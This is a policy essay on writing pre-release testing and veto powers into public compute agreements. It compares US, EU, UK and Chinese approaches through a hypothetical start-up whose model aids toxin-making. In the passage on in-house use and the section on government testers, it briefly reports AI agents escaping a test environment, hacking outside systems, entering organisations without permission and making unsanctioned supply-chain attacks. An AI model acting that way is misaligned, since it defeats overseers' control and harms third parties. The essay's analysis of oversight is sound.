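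Khan accepts the value of not putting "a single government censor" between a company and release. OpenAI has a practical reason for caution, since CAISI is small and would need time to build expertise and credibility. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in keeping the decision for itself.

The blueprint also says that no single lab should decide the pace of AI innovation, which is hard to reconcile with letting each lab decide on its own releases. OpenAI seems to answer that labs would make the individual decisions while lawmakers used the test results to change the rules. That is reasonable if society can recover from a bad release and learn from it, but Khan's objection is about releases from which society couldn't recover.

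### What a compute agreement would have to say

A government could put OpenAI's design into a compute agreement without waiting for Congress to pass a law, but it would have to change which models must be tested. OpenAI's testing duty covers only the most capable models, so an agreement with the same threshold would exempt almost everyone who now receives public compute. The agreement could instead require testing for any general-purpose model above a set amount of training compute and any model that designs organisms or proteins. It should also cover later versions that the developer fine-tunes on other machines.

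Larkfield would have to give the institute the model and its safeguards as it plans to release them, and the institute would have to share its findings with Larkfield. The executive order's "as appropriate" is too weak, because Larkfield can't respond to a report it hasn't seen. If part of a finding is classified, the agreement could require a version that explains what needs fixing without revealing the classified details.

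The agreement should state that the institute may recommend changes but may not forbid release, and that rejecting a recommendation is not a breach. Without the second statement, the funder could threaten to cut off Larkfield's compute whenever it disliked the company's response to a recommendation, and the report would become an informal veto. The funder also needs to decide whether it may count a rejected recommendation against Larkfield's next application. Doing so would give the report more force, but Larkfield should know about that rule before signing.

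The publication clause needs the most work. Khan lists what OpenAI's transparency rules leave out: the required contents, the schedule, the place of filing, someone to settle disputes over redactions, and a confidential full copy for a regulator. A compute agreement could fill these gaps as follows:

- Before release, Larkfield files a report on a public register. For each serious finding it gives the institute's recommendation, what Larkfield did about it, and its reasons if it did nothing.
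- Larkfield may remove details that would help an attacker or expose a trade secret, but it sends the full version to the institute and the funder.
- If the institute thinks Larkfield has removed too much, a person whom both sides named in advance decides.
- Larkfield must file even if the government stops the institute from publishing. Where the findings are classified, it states that the test took place and whether it accepted the recommendations.
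- A director signs the report, so that at least one member of the board has read it.

In Britain these terms would fit the existing contracts fairly easily, because users of Isambard-AI already have a duty to publish, and the terms would extend it. The redaction rule would have to take priority over that duty.

The penalties, such as repaying the value of the compute, should apply to skipping the test, withholding information or failing to file. The agreement should also say that a completed test is not government approval of the model, so that Larkfield can't advertise it as one. A contract between Larkfield and the state can't settle what the company owes to people its model injures, so the liability that OpenAI relies on would still have to come from legislation or the courts.

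## How does a binding veto work?

OpenAI wants developers to keep the final decision on release, while Anthropic wants the government to have legal authority to "block or deter" dangerous models. Anthropic argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI is advancing too fast for transparency rules alone to be enough. Its June 2026 *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how such a veto could work and offers several options where the company is unsure.

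The EU and China already have powers of this kind. The European Commission can restrict general-purpose AI models, and has been able to enforce the rules on them since 2 August 2026. China has required official approval for most public chatbots since 2023. In the United States, senators spent September negotiating a power to block unsafe models. They had published no text by the middle of the month (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), and the talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). These rules and proposals all apply to AI companies generally, regardless of who pays for their compute.

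### Which developers it covers

Anthropic's veto would apply to a developer only if it trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Larkfield, the start-up whose model helps novices make a toxin, would be exempt because it meets none of these conditions. The largest allocation from Britain's published routes provides about a fifth of the compute threshold.

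The money tests spare small companies the cost of compliance. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that Anthropic would be accused of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance, and the tests also weaken that accusation. But like OpenAI's threshold, the tests would exempt almost everyone who signs a compute agreement.

A drafter could drop them and keep Anthropic's list of dangers: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that makes any of these worse. Anthropic expects that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually have to replace the compute threshold, because dangerous models may become cheaper to train.

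### What triggers a stop order

Under Anthropic's framework, a government agency would review the reports that developers and their outside evaluators publish. It could act on any of these grounds:

- The developer hasn't completed and published the required reports or independent evaluation.
- The evaluator wasn't independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
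- The developer's own risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with their safeguards.

Most of these grounds concern the quality of the testing, so the agency could act against a developer that skipped or rushed the tests without having to show that the developer's model was dangerous. To act on the danger, the agency would need a finding from the developer or the evaluator. One of Anthropic's optional safeguards makes this explicit by barring the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. If these rules covered Larkfield, and its evaluator judged the toxin filter adequate, government scientists who disagreed could not stop the model.

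This would make it harder for officials to use the veto against a company they dislike. But the outcome would then depend heavily on who chooses the evaluator. Anthropic recognises that developers may shop around for a lenient one, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best to high-stakes cases.

A dangerous model could also reach the public before the agency acted, because the framework doesn't require approval before release. Developers would publish a system card when they release a significantly more capable or less protected model, and a broader risk report at least every six months. After a violation, the agency could seek fines and a ban on "further covered models" until the developer corrected the problem. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on a model already in use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seemed to want something stricter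 in an essay published with the framework. He wrote that the release of models that fall short of high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed".

The EU doesn't make every model wait for a test either. Under *Article 92* of the AI Act (European Commission, online edition), the AI Office may evaluate a model when the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, so officials can hear about it before launch. But in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission describes technical dialogue with developers as its first choice and formal powers as a fallback. The Office therefore has to notice a problem and decide to act. In May, Christoph (2026) warned in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office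 Actually Have?* that the unit responsible for the riskiest models was small.

China comes closest to a binding veto over release. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services require a security assessment and an official filing for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, a company tests its model, submits the results and waits for the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, to accept the filing before launching the service to the public. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, so a state can run pre-release approval on a fairly large scale. But the Chinese tests concentrate on political and social content, which is far easier for officials to check than how useful a model would be to someone making a weapon.

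A compute programme has far fewer models to check. Sovereign AI's first group of recipients had six companies, so a safety institute could plausibly examine one model from each before release.

### How much proof, and who has to provide it

Test results are often ambiguous. Suppose the testers extract instructions for the toxin from Larkfield's model but can't tell whether a novice could follow them in a laboratory. Larkfield can release the model if the authority has to prove that it is dangerous, but not if Larkfield has to prove that it is safe.

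Anthropic splits this burden. The developer has to produce the evidence, and missing evidence counts against the developer. Once the evidence is complete, the agency can act only if that evidence contains a finding of significant risk, so an ambiguous result favours release.

In China the company has to show that its service passes. A 2024 technical standard required a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer. With fixed pass marks, a developer knows exactly what it must achieve, but it also has an incentive to train for the test, which may do little for safety.

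The Senate negotiators considered requiring developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Under the plan described in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026), the commerce secretary could demand this proof and send auditors to test a company's products. It was unclear what counted as reasonable. Three days earlier, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) had reported that the government would also be able to block models "deemed unsafe". Companies could challenge such a decision in federal court, but the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have.

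How strong the proof should be depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. Call the harm from releasing a dangerous model *H*, the cost of holding back a safe one *C*, and the probability that the model is dangerous *p*. Holding the model is better when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If a catastrophe would do a thousand times as much harm as holding the model, the authority should hold it whenever the probability of catastrophe is above about 0.1 per cent. The usual standard of proof in civil cases, "more likely than not", would let through a model with a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Nobody can estimate such probabilities precisely, and an authority that applied the formula literally might hold nearly everything. Still, a veto meant for catastrophes should require proof of a serious risk, but not proof that the harm is likely. Anthropic's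 wording does this, although it doesn't specify how large a "significant" risk is.

Under EU law, *Article 93* requires a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk before the European Commission can use an evaluation to demand safeguards. It requires only that restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model be "necessary and appropriate".

In urgent cases, the Commission can act on less evidence. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), adopted in July, lets the Commission keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage, for instance to health, and a prima facie finding that the developer broke the Act. A prima facie finding rests on evidence that looks sufficient before anyone has had a full chance to rebut it.

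The same regulation lets the Commission gather evidence by demanding access to the weights and to the machines that host the model. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging, so that the company can't watch what the testers try. A compute agreement should include these powers, because testers who see only the finished product may miss what the model can do without its filter.

### Orders and penalties

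A ban on further models would be a heavy sanction for a company that releases a new one every few months. Larkfield has only one model, so the ban would not affect Larkfield unless it covered that model. A stop order under a compute agreement should therefore identify the model and version it applies to, give the finding behind it, explain what Larkfield could change to have it lifted, and say whether Larkfield can keep using the model for research in the meantime.

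The AI Act calls the Commission's orders "requests", but the European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines for a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply. The Commission can also make binding any safeguards a developer offers during talks. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The enforcement steps reported by mid-October were much milder. The AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

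The largest EU fine is 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3 per cent would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet. For a start-up with €2 million in sales, it would be €60,000, so the €15 million limit would apply instead.

Anthropic wants civil penalties that grow with global revenue and with repeated violations, but it doesn't suggest a rate. Such penalties would be small for a company that hasn't sold anything yet. Anthropic also doesn't list a separate penalty for defying a ban. Under one of its options, the agency would have to get the ban from a court, and a developer that ignored the court could presumably be held in contempt.

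### Later versions and in-house use

Developers change their models constantly, and an authority can't retest every small update. Anthropic's rule for system cards offers a workable way to decide which updates to retest. Under that rule, a developer would have to publish a new card if a model is materially more capable in one of the listed risk areas than anything the developer has deployed before. It would also have to publish one if it deploys a model with materially weaker safeguards than it gave an earlier model of similar or greater ability.

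Under a compute agreement, either change could require new clearance. If Larkfield removed the toxin filter in the autumn, it would need permission again even though the weights were the same. Larkfield would have a strong incentive to say that a change wasn't "material", so it should have to tell the institute about every new version and let the institute decide which changes are material.

A veto is harder to apply to a model's use inside the company. This summer, an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model got into three outside organisations without permission. The EU AI Office requested information from both companies after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

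Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these cases. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu's legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) calls this a structural gap, because a lab can run a dangerous model for months without placing it on the market. However, developers must notify the Commission while they are still building their most advanced models, so at least one duty starts before release.

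Anthropic's risk reports would cover models used in-house that are substantially riskier than the ones on sale. The company uses "deployment" for both internal and external use, which suggests that a ban on deployment could cover both, but it doesn't say so explicitly. ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups asked the Senate in a joint letter for more examination of models before internal or external deployment.

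A compute agreement can avoid the dispute over the AI Act by covering in-house use explicitly. Larkfield's staff need to run the model to finish and test it, so a total ban would make no sense. The agreement could instead forbid them from connecting the model to the internet or giving it control of other systems until the institute has tested it.

### Why a recall fails once the weights are public

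Larkfield can obey a recall order for a service by switching off the servers. If it has published the weights, though, it no longer controls the model. Copies on other people's machines will still work, and any of those people can upload them again, perhaps from a country where the order has no force.

Publishing the weights also removes most safeguards. A filter that runs on Larkfield's servers doesn't protect people from a copy running elsewhere. Larkfield may have trained the model to refuse dangerous questions, but anyone with the weights can train it to answer them. If Larkfield discovers a problem later, it can publish a safer version, but the people it most needs to stop will keep using the old one.

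A veto over publishing a model's weights has to come before they are published. An agreement could require two clearances, one for offering the model as a service and another for publishing its weights. Larkfield could then launch the service first, and the institute would see how people try to misuse it before deciding whether to let anyone download the model.

### Writing a veto into a compute agreement

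In the simplest version, Larkfield promises not to make the model available outside the company until the authority named in the agreement clears it in writing. The promise should also cover intermediate copies saved during training, later versions, and any model that Larkfield trains on this one's answers. Without that last part, Larkfield could use the uncleared model to train a similar one on rented chips, then release the new model.

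English courts will normally issue an injunction, an order backed by the threat of punishment, to enforce a promise not to do something. The government could therefore stop a release, but only if it learned of the plan in time. Larkfield should have to give notice of its release date, and the agreement should specify that the government may seek an injunction without first proving that it would lose money.

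The government has much stronger protection if the weights stay on the public system until the authority clears the model, because Larkfield then can't publish it even if it breaks the agreement. The cluster's operator would store the weights in an area that Larkfield's staff can use but can't copy from. The institute would test the model there, and the operator would transfer the weights to Larkfield once the authority had cleared it. Larkfield could keep building its product over a monitored connection, though this would use public chips that other projects need.

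The operator could also limit how much data leaves the cluster. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. With a limit of one gigabyte a day, Larkfield would need 200 days to smuggle it out, or 50 if it compressed the file to a quarter of its size. But a biology model with a billion parameters takes up only two gigabytes, so Larkfield could smuggle it out in two days. For small models, the operator would have to inspect what users export.

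This arrangement has drawbacks for both sides. The state has to protect a collection of valuable and possibly dangerous models from thieves. Larkfield has to trust the operator with its main asset, and may struggle to raise money if investors know it can't take the model away. Holding the weights also offers no protection after clearance, so if the institute finds a new danger in the released service six months later, the government will need a clause that obliges Larkfield to suspend it.

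The agreement could give Larkfield another reason to keep its promise by making it repay the value of the compute if it releases the model without clearance. But repayment alone might not be enough. At an assumed price of £2 per GPU hour, a million hours are worth £2 million. If Larkfield expects to earn £50 million from the model, it might well repay the £2 million and release without clearance.

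A larger fixed sum would deter it better, but English law sets a limit. In *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that a party can't enforce a payment out of all proportion to its legitimate interest in having the promise kept. Preventing a catastrophe is a very strong interest, so a sum well above the cost of the compute might be enforceable. The government would have a better case if it explained its reasoning in the agreement and set lower sums for minor breaches, such as a late notice of release.

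As with liability, a large sum means little to a start-up that couldn't pay it. The programme could ask for a guarantee from a bank or a wealthy investor, although the start-ups that most need public compute may be the least able to get one.

Larkfield might also sell the model or go bankrupt. A contract generally binds only the parties that signed it, so a buyer could claim the veto didn't apply. The agreement should forbid any transfer of the weights before clearance unless the new owner accepts the same terms. If the weights are still on the public cluster, the operator can refuse to hand them over until the buyer signs.

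## Who should make the decision?

Larkfield's compute agreement has to specify who makes the decision, and there are six realistic candidates. Those that know the most about the model also tend to have the most to gain or lose from its release.

| Decision-holder | What it knows best | Whom it answers to | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it built the model and what its own tests found | Owners, investors, customers | Releases too much |
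| Safety institute | Test results, including comparisons between developers | The department it belongs to | Blocks too much, if it has a veto |
| Agency that owns the computers | The project plan and the training run | The minister responsible for the programme | Releases too much |
| Minister | Intelligence, diplomacy, politics | Head of government, legislature, voters | Either, depending on the week's news |
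| Independent board | What others submit, plus its members' expertise | Whoever appoints and can remove its members | Depends on who its members are |
| Court | The law and the evidence each side presents | Higher courts | Favours the side that doesn't have to prove its case |

### The developer

Larkfield's engineers know its model better than any tester does, including what went into the training data, which safeguards they abandoned and which results worried them. But the company would bear most of the losses from a delay and only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe.

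The formula for when to hold a model, *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*), shows how much this matters. Suppose holding back a safe model costs £1 million, all borne by Larkfield, and releasing a dangerous one does £1 billion of harm. A decision-holder that counted all the harm would use the same 0.1 per cent threshold as before. But if Larkfield is worth £10 million, it can't lose more than that. If it counted only its own losses, it would hold the model only when *p* was above 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9 per cent. Founders also have consciences and reputations, so the real gap is probably smaller.

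Outsiders may also not hear about the warning signs. In their September letter to the Senate, ARI and other groups complained that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They called for binding government standards and independent auditors to check compliance. This is a reason not to let the developer decide alone, but it leaves open who in government should rule on a particular model.

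### The safety institute

Britain's institute has never sought to decide whether models are released. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that it "is not a regulator" and "will not hold responsibility for any release decisions". Its tests are not meant to certify any system as safe, because they may miss some of a model's capabilities. techUK (2024), a trade association, reported that the institute described itself as a "supplementary layer of oversight". The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, still describes itself as a research organisation.

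In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would give the AI Security Institute binding powers. The minister replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The government has since become more open to new law. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would consider regulation to force testing before release if it were needed (ITPro, *Reports*), although compulsory testing would still not be a veto.

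There is a good case for letting the testers decide. They have seen the model fail, they can compare it with other companies' models, and some of their tests need secret knowledge that only governments hold. But they know much less about how a delay would harm Larkfield or its customers. A veto would also probably make the institute too cautious, because the public would blame it if a model it had cleared caused a disaster, while few people would notice a useful model it had held back.

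### Would a veto make developers less candid?

Developers may show more to a tester without a veto. The institute's director, Oliver Ilott, told a standards summit that developers submitted their models because they wanted to hear about problems, MLex reported. The institute had no power to require them to do so. Its testers often get to work with many of a model's protections removed, according to Eastern Eye.

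Suppose Larkfield's engineers suspect that their model can give users dangerous information about toxins. If the institute can only advise, Larkfield can get free expert help by telling the testers. But if the institute can block the launch, the engineers might not mention their suspicion unless the testers ask. The testers would then miss more dangers, which would cancel some of the veto's benefit.

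This argument is weaker for a compute condition than for voluntary testing, because Larkfield has already given up its right to refuse the test. Still, a contract can compel access more easily than candour. *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the field has no shared definition of access. Larkfield might satisfy a vague clause by providing only a connection to the finished product. The agreement should therefore list what Larkfield must hand over, including its own test results. It could also reward disclosure by giving Larkfield time to fix any danger it reports before the authority considers a stop order.

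Nobody seems to have measured how much less candid a veto would make developers. Ilott was describing a country without a veto, so his experience can't show what developers would do under one. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants Britain to create a separate regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). That might preserve some candour because the testers would not issue the orders, but Larkfield would still know that their report was going to the regulator.

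### The state as investor and user

The agency that owns the cluster knows what Larkfield proposed to build and how much compute Larkfield used. It knows much less about how dangerous the model is, and it wants its compute programme to look successful. If it has given Larkfield a million GPU hours, a stop order may leave it with nothing to show for them. A commercial cloud provider has less reason to resist a stop order, because the developer pays it whether or not the model is released.

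This conflict of interest is particular to public compute. The state has paid for the model and may also own part of the company, whereas a food inspector's employer didn't pay for the meat. If Sovereign AI used a right of first refusal to buy a stake in Larkfield, the government would lose money by blocking Larkfield's model and might make money by blocking a competitor's.

The state may also want to use the model, which can bias the decision in either direction. A defence ministry that needs the model urgently has a reason to clear it too soon. An intelligence agency might want to keep a model that finds unknown software flaws to itself. It could present that preference as a safety concern, and if the test results were secret, outsiders couldn't check the claim.

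American policy already mixes these roles. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in October Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his AI czar. The official who oversees the intelligence agencies now also leads domestic technology policy.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would combine the roles in one department. The Secretary of Energy would run a testing programme for advanced AI. Developers that didn't comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The two senators were still pressing for a vote this September, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

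The bill would apply to advanced AI generally, whoever paid for the compute. The Energy Department is a reasonable tester, since its laboratories employ nuclear weapons scientists and run some of the world's fastest computers. But it also leads the Genesis Mission, so if a partner trained a self-improving model on the department's machines, the department would be testing a model it had funded and wanted to use.

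Britain divides the work between Bristol, UKRI and the safety institute, which is part of the Cabinet Office. But one minister, Narayan, speaks for both safety and growth. In his September statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), he promised that Britain would seize the opportunities of AI and described the government's response to a series of incidents. The Cabinet Office and the business department jointly issued his October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026).

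### A minister

Ministers can weigh considerations that testers can't, such as a diplomatic crisis or a classified threat, and voters can eventually remove them. They can also act quickly. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

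The government didn't at first disclose its concern, which turned out to be a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The department lifted the last of the controls after 18 days of private negotiation. Warner and four other Democratic senators accepted that the government may have had real security worries, but they had to write to the administration in August to ask which officials assess models, who makes the decisions and what criteria they use. Outsiders had little basis for judging whether the emergency shutdown or the full clearance was right.

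A minister who decides such cases needs advisers who will report unwelcome results. CAISI's position has become less secure in this respect. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and a wish to have CAISI's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI.

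In November, two former officials said that the White House arrangement was informal, according to ABC News. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. It needs the money, as its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It also lacks a permanent leader. The administration hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

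A government tester can be close to power and still publish unwelcome findings. Britain's AI Security Institute is also near the centre of government, and its vice-chair, Jade Leung, serves as a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Five days after announcing her appointment, the government let the institute publish its finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. The institute has also published a report on an agent that misbehaved during the institute's own cyber tests. Whether testers can publish, and who can dismiss their director, should therefore probably matter more in a compute agreement than how close they are to the centre of government.

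### An independent board

Senator Mark Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and set a 45-day access period. On 29 September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Ted Cruz objected. Cruz complained that the bill would give the board and the department too much authority. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that Cruz had been working on his own bill with Senators Klobuchar and Thune, so he was not against all legislation.

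The complaint about the board's authority would apply to some degree to any body that could stop a release, but it is weaker against a compute condition, which developers are free to refuse. The complaint about the department is harder to answer. Commerce issued the June order against Anthropic, and part of its job is to promote American business. A board inside Commerce might not be very independent of the department's politics or its enthusiasm for industry.

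Warner's earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), details one way Congress might set up such a board. The heads of five agencies and departments, including the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Treasury, would each appoint at least one member. The Commerce Secretary would add outside experts, some from AI companies and some with no ties to them. Members would serve terms of up to three years, elect their own chair and decide by majority vote.

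That board would work out which capabilities pose a serious risk and write best practices, but it would have no veto. The NSA would get access to models before release and offer voluntary guidance. If a developer withheld access, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would refer it to the Attorney General, who would enforce the law. This division of work is sensible, but the Commerce Secretary would still choose every outside expert.

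The bill would also require members to disclose financial ties and stay out of votes that would directly benefit them or their employers. These rules are necessary, but many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them, so recusal could deprive a board of its best-informed members just when it needs them. A compute programme could reduce the problem by recruiting from universities and from retired engineers, and by letting conflicted experts answer questions without voting.

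A board for a public cluster could be small. It would meet only a few times a year if each group of recipients produced about six models. Several bodies should appoint its members, and nobody should be able to dismiss them over an unpopular decision.

### A court

Judges are the candidates least likely to care whether Larkfield's model succeeds, but they are also the least equipped to decide whether a novice could follow its instructions for making a toxin. They would hear from rival experts, perhaps with some of the evidence classified, and in ambiguous cases they would rule against whichever side had the burden of proof.

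A court is more useful for enforcing the agreement while the proper authority decides. To grant an injunction, the judge needs to know only what Larkfield promised, not whether the model is dangerous.

### Separating funder, tester and decision-holder

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to a similar concentration of roles in Executive Order 14409. The director of the NSA helps set the classified standard for a "covered frontier model" and then decides which models meet it. Without an outside check, nobody with the right expertise can catch a mistake. The objection would matter much more if the same official could also forbid a release.

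The Federation proposes putting federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, between developers and the government. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the companies they would assess. Agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the centres, so they would not be independent of a government that wanted to use the model.

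Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), licensed independent organisations would assess developers instead. This would move the testers further from the state, but an organisation that relied on developers for business could have a different conflict of interest.

A compute agreement could split the roles among three separate bodies. Sovereign AI would fund Larkfield, the safety institute would test the model, and a board would make the decision. Sovereign AI could tell the board about the downsides of a delay, but it would have no vote and no control over the institute's budget.

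The Federation accepts that adding an assessor takes time and resources, but thinks this is manageable because its chosen centres already have secure facilities and staff. In Larkfield's case, suppose the tests take 20 days. A single body that both tested and decided could issue its decision on day 21. With separate bodies, the institute might need three days to write a report that outsiders can follow, Larkfield five days to respond, and the board four days to read both and meet. The decision would then come on day 32, two days after the 30-day window closes. The agreement would need a longer window, or the institute would have to finish testing sooner.

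Most models wouldn't need the full procedure. If the institute found nothing serious, its report could clear the model without a board meeting. If one model in ten went to the board and each waited an extra 11 days, the average wait would rise by about one day. The institute could then clear a dangerous model by writing a mild report, so any board member should be able to send a case to the board before the clearance takes effect.

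## What happens when the testers run out of time?

The safety institute needs 20 days to test Larkfield's model, and the testing window lasts 30 days. If the institute has other models to test first and can't begin until 25 days have passed, it will find the toxin problem on day 45, 15 days after the window closes.

The outcome depends on the default rule in the compute agreement. If the rule allows release, Larkfield can publish the weights on day 31, two weeks before anyone knows about the toxin. If the rule extends the hold, the model stays inside the company until the testers finish. But if the model had been harmless, the same hold would have delayed its release by 15 days without preventing any harm.

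Either rule can be combined with either design, though some combinations are odd. Under information-only testing with a continuing hold, Larkfield might wait months for a report that it is free to ignore. Under a veto with release by default, the authority might issue a stop order on day 29 just because the tests are unfinished, so running out of time would block release instead of allowing it. The agreement should state whether unfinished testing is a valid ground for a stop order.

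### Bargaining over the window

The best-documented argument over the length of a testing window concerned the US executive order of June 2026. The draft that Trump was due to sign on 21 May would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* cites a Politico report that he rejected the draft after speaking with David Sacks, his former AI czar. A memo from the Washington lobbying firm BGR says some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. The order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called this a minor win for the industry, since the rest of the order was much the same as the draft.

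The voluntary scheme gives the government "up to" 30 days of access, so a developer that offers one week is still within it. This period comes before the developer shares the model with "trusted partners", whom it chooses together with the government. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that the order envisages this limited release before the public one. If officials kept their access during the limited release, they could still tell the developer about a problem found on day 45 before the public had the model.

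U.S. Senator Warner's two bills set minimum periods instead. His July bill would require developers to give the NSA the weights, and the software needed to run them, at least 21 days before release. A developer that broke this rule would be fined at least $100,000 a day unless it withdrew the model and handed over access within seven days of a warning. His September bill, which Senator Cruz blocked, would have required at least 45 days. On the day Cruz blocked it, House Speaker Mike Johnson was at the White House with the heads of the AI companies, promising "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

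*From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, points out that the July bill doesn't make release wait for the tests or specify what happens if they take longer than 21 days. Since nothing in the bill would forbid release on day 22, the developer could presumably go ahead. The executive order probably has the same effect, because it rules out any mandatory preclearance.

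Under the bill's penalty clause, a developer that broke the access rule would owe the fine for every day its model was available without the NSA's guidance, so delays by the NSA could increase the total. A developer that gave access on time would owe nothing, however long the guidance took.

### OpenAI's rule and the reply to it

OpenAI's blueprint proposes that Congress set a deadline for CAISI's evaluations. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff, hardware or anything else, the developer could deploy "without penalty". The blueprint doesn't suggest how long the deadline should be.

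Khan thinks automatic permission is backwards for a safety rule, because the model is released precisely when the evaluator is too busy to check it. She proposes either funding CAISI well enough to keep up or replacing the automatic permission with a time-limited extension.

OpenAI has a partial answer. Testing would become compulsory only once CAISI had the capacity for it, so missed deadlines should then be rare. But capacity that is adequate in the first year may fall short by the third if more developers cross the threshold or the tests get harder. A budget cut would have the same effect. In any of these cases, a model could go untested through no fault of its developer.

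OpenAI's rule has merit because without it, a hostile or badly run government could block a company's product by failing to act. An extension with a firm end limits this danger and gives the testers more time, but whoever drafts the rule still has to decide what happens when the extension runs out.

### How long testers have had

Institutes rarely publish how many days they had with a model, so most figures come from the press and private testers. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days with newer models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before its release that April, and about four weeks with GPT-5 that summer.

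The British and American institutes published the results of their joint tests of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. They warned that their time and resources were limited, and that they might have found more with more of both.

One person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing, after a 45-day window would have closed. This is one anonymous account of an old model, and testers now have much better tools. OpenAI expects outside assessors to use AI, which could speed up their work considerably. Some tests will stay slow, because testing whether a model helps novices in a laboratory means recruiting novices and waiting for them to finish.

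### A queue with one team

Even a long testing window may be too short if models have to queue. The following example uses invented numbers but standard queueing theory.

One team tests one model at a time, in order of arrival. A new model arrives every 12 days on average, and a test takes 10 days on average. The gaps between arrivals and the test lengths both vary at random, with short ones common and very long ones occasional (an exponential distribution). The average model waits 50 days for its test to start, and its developer gets a result 60 days after the model arrives, even though the team could test about 36 models a year and receives only about 30.

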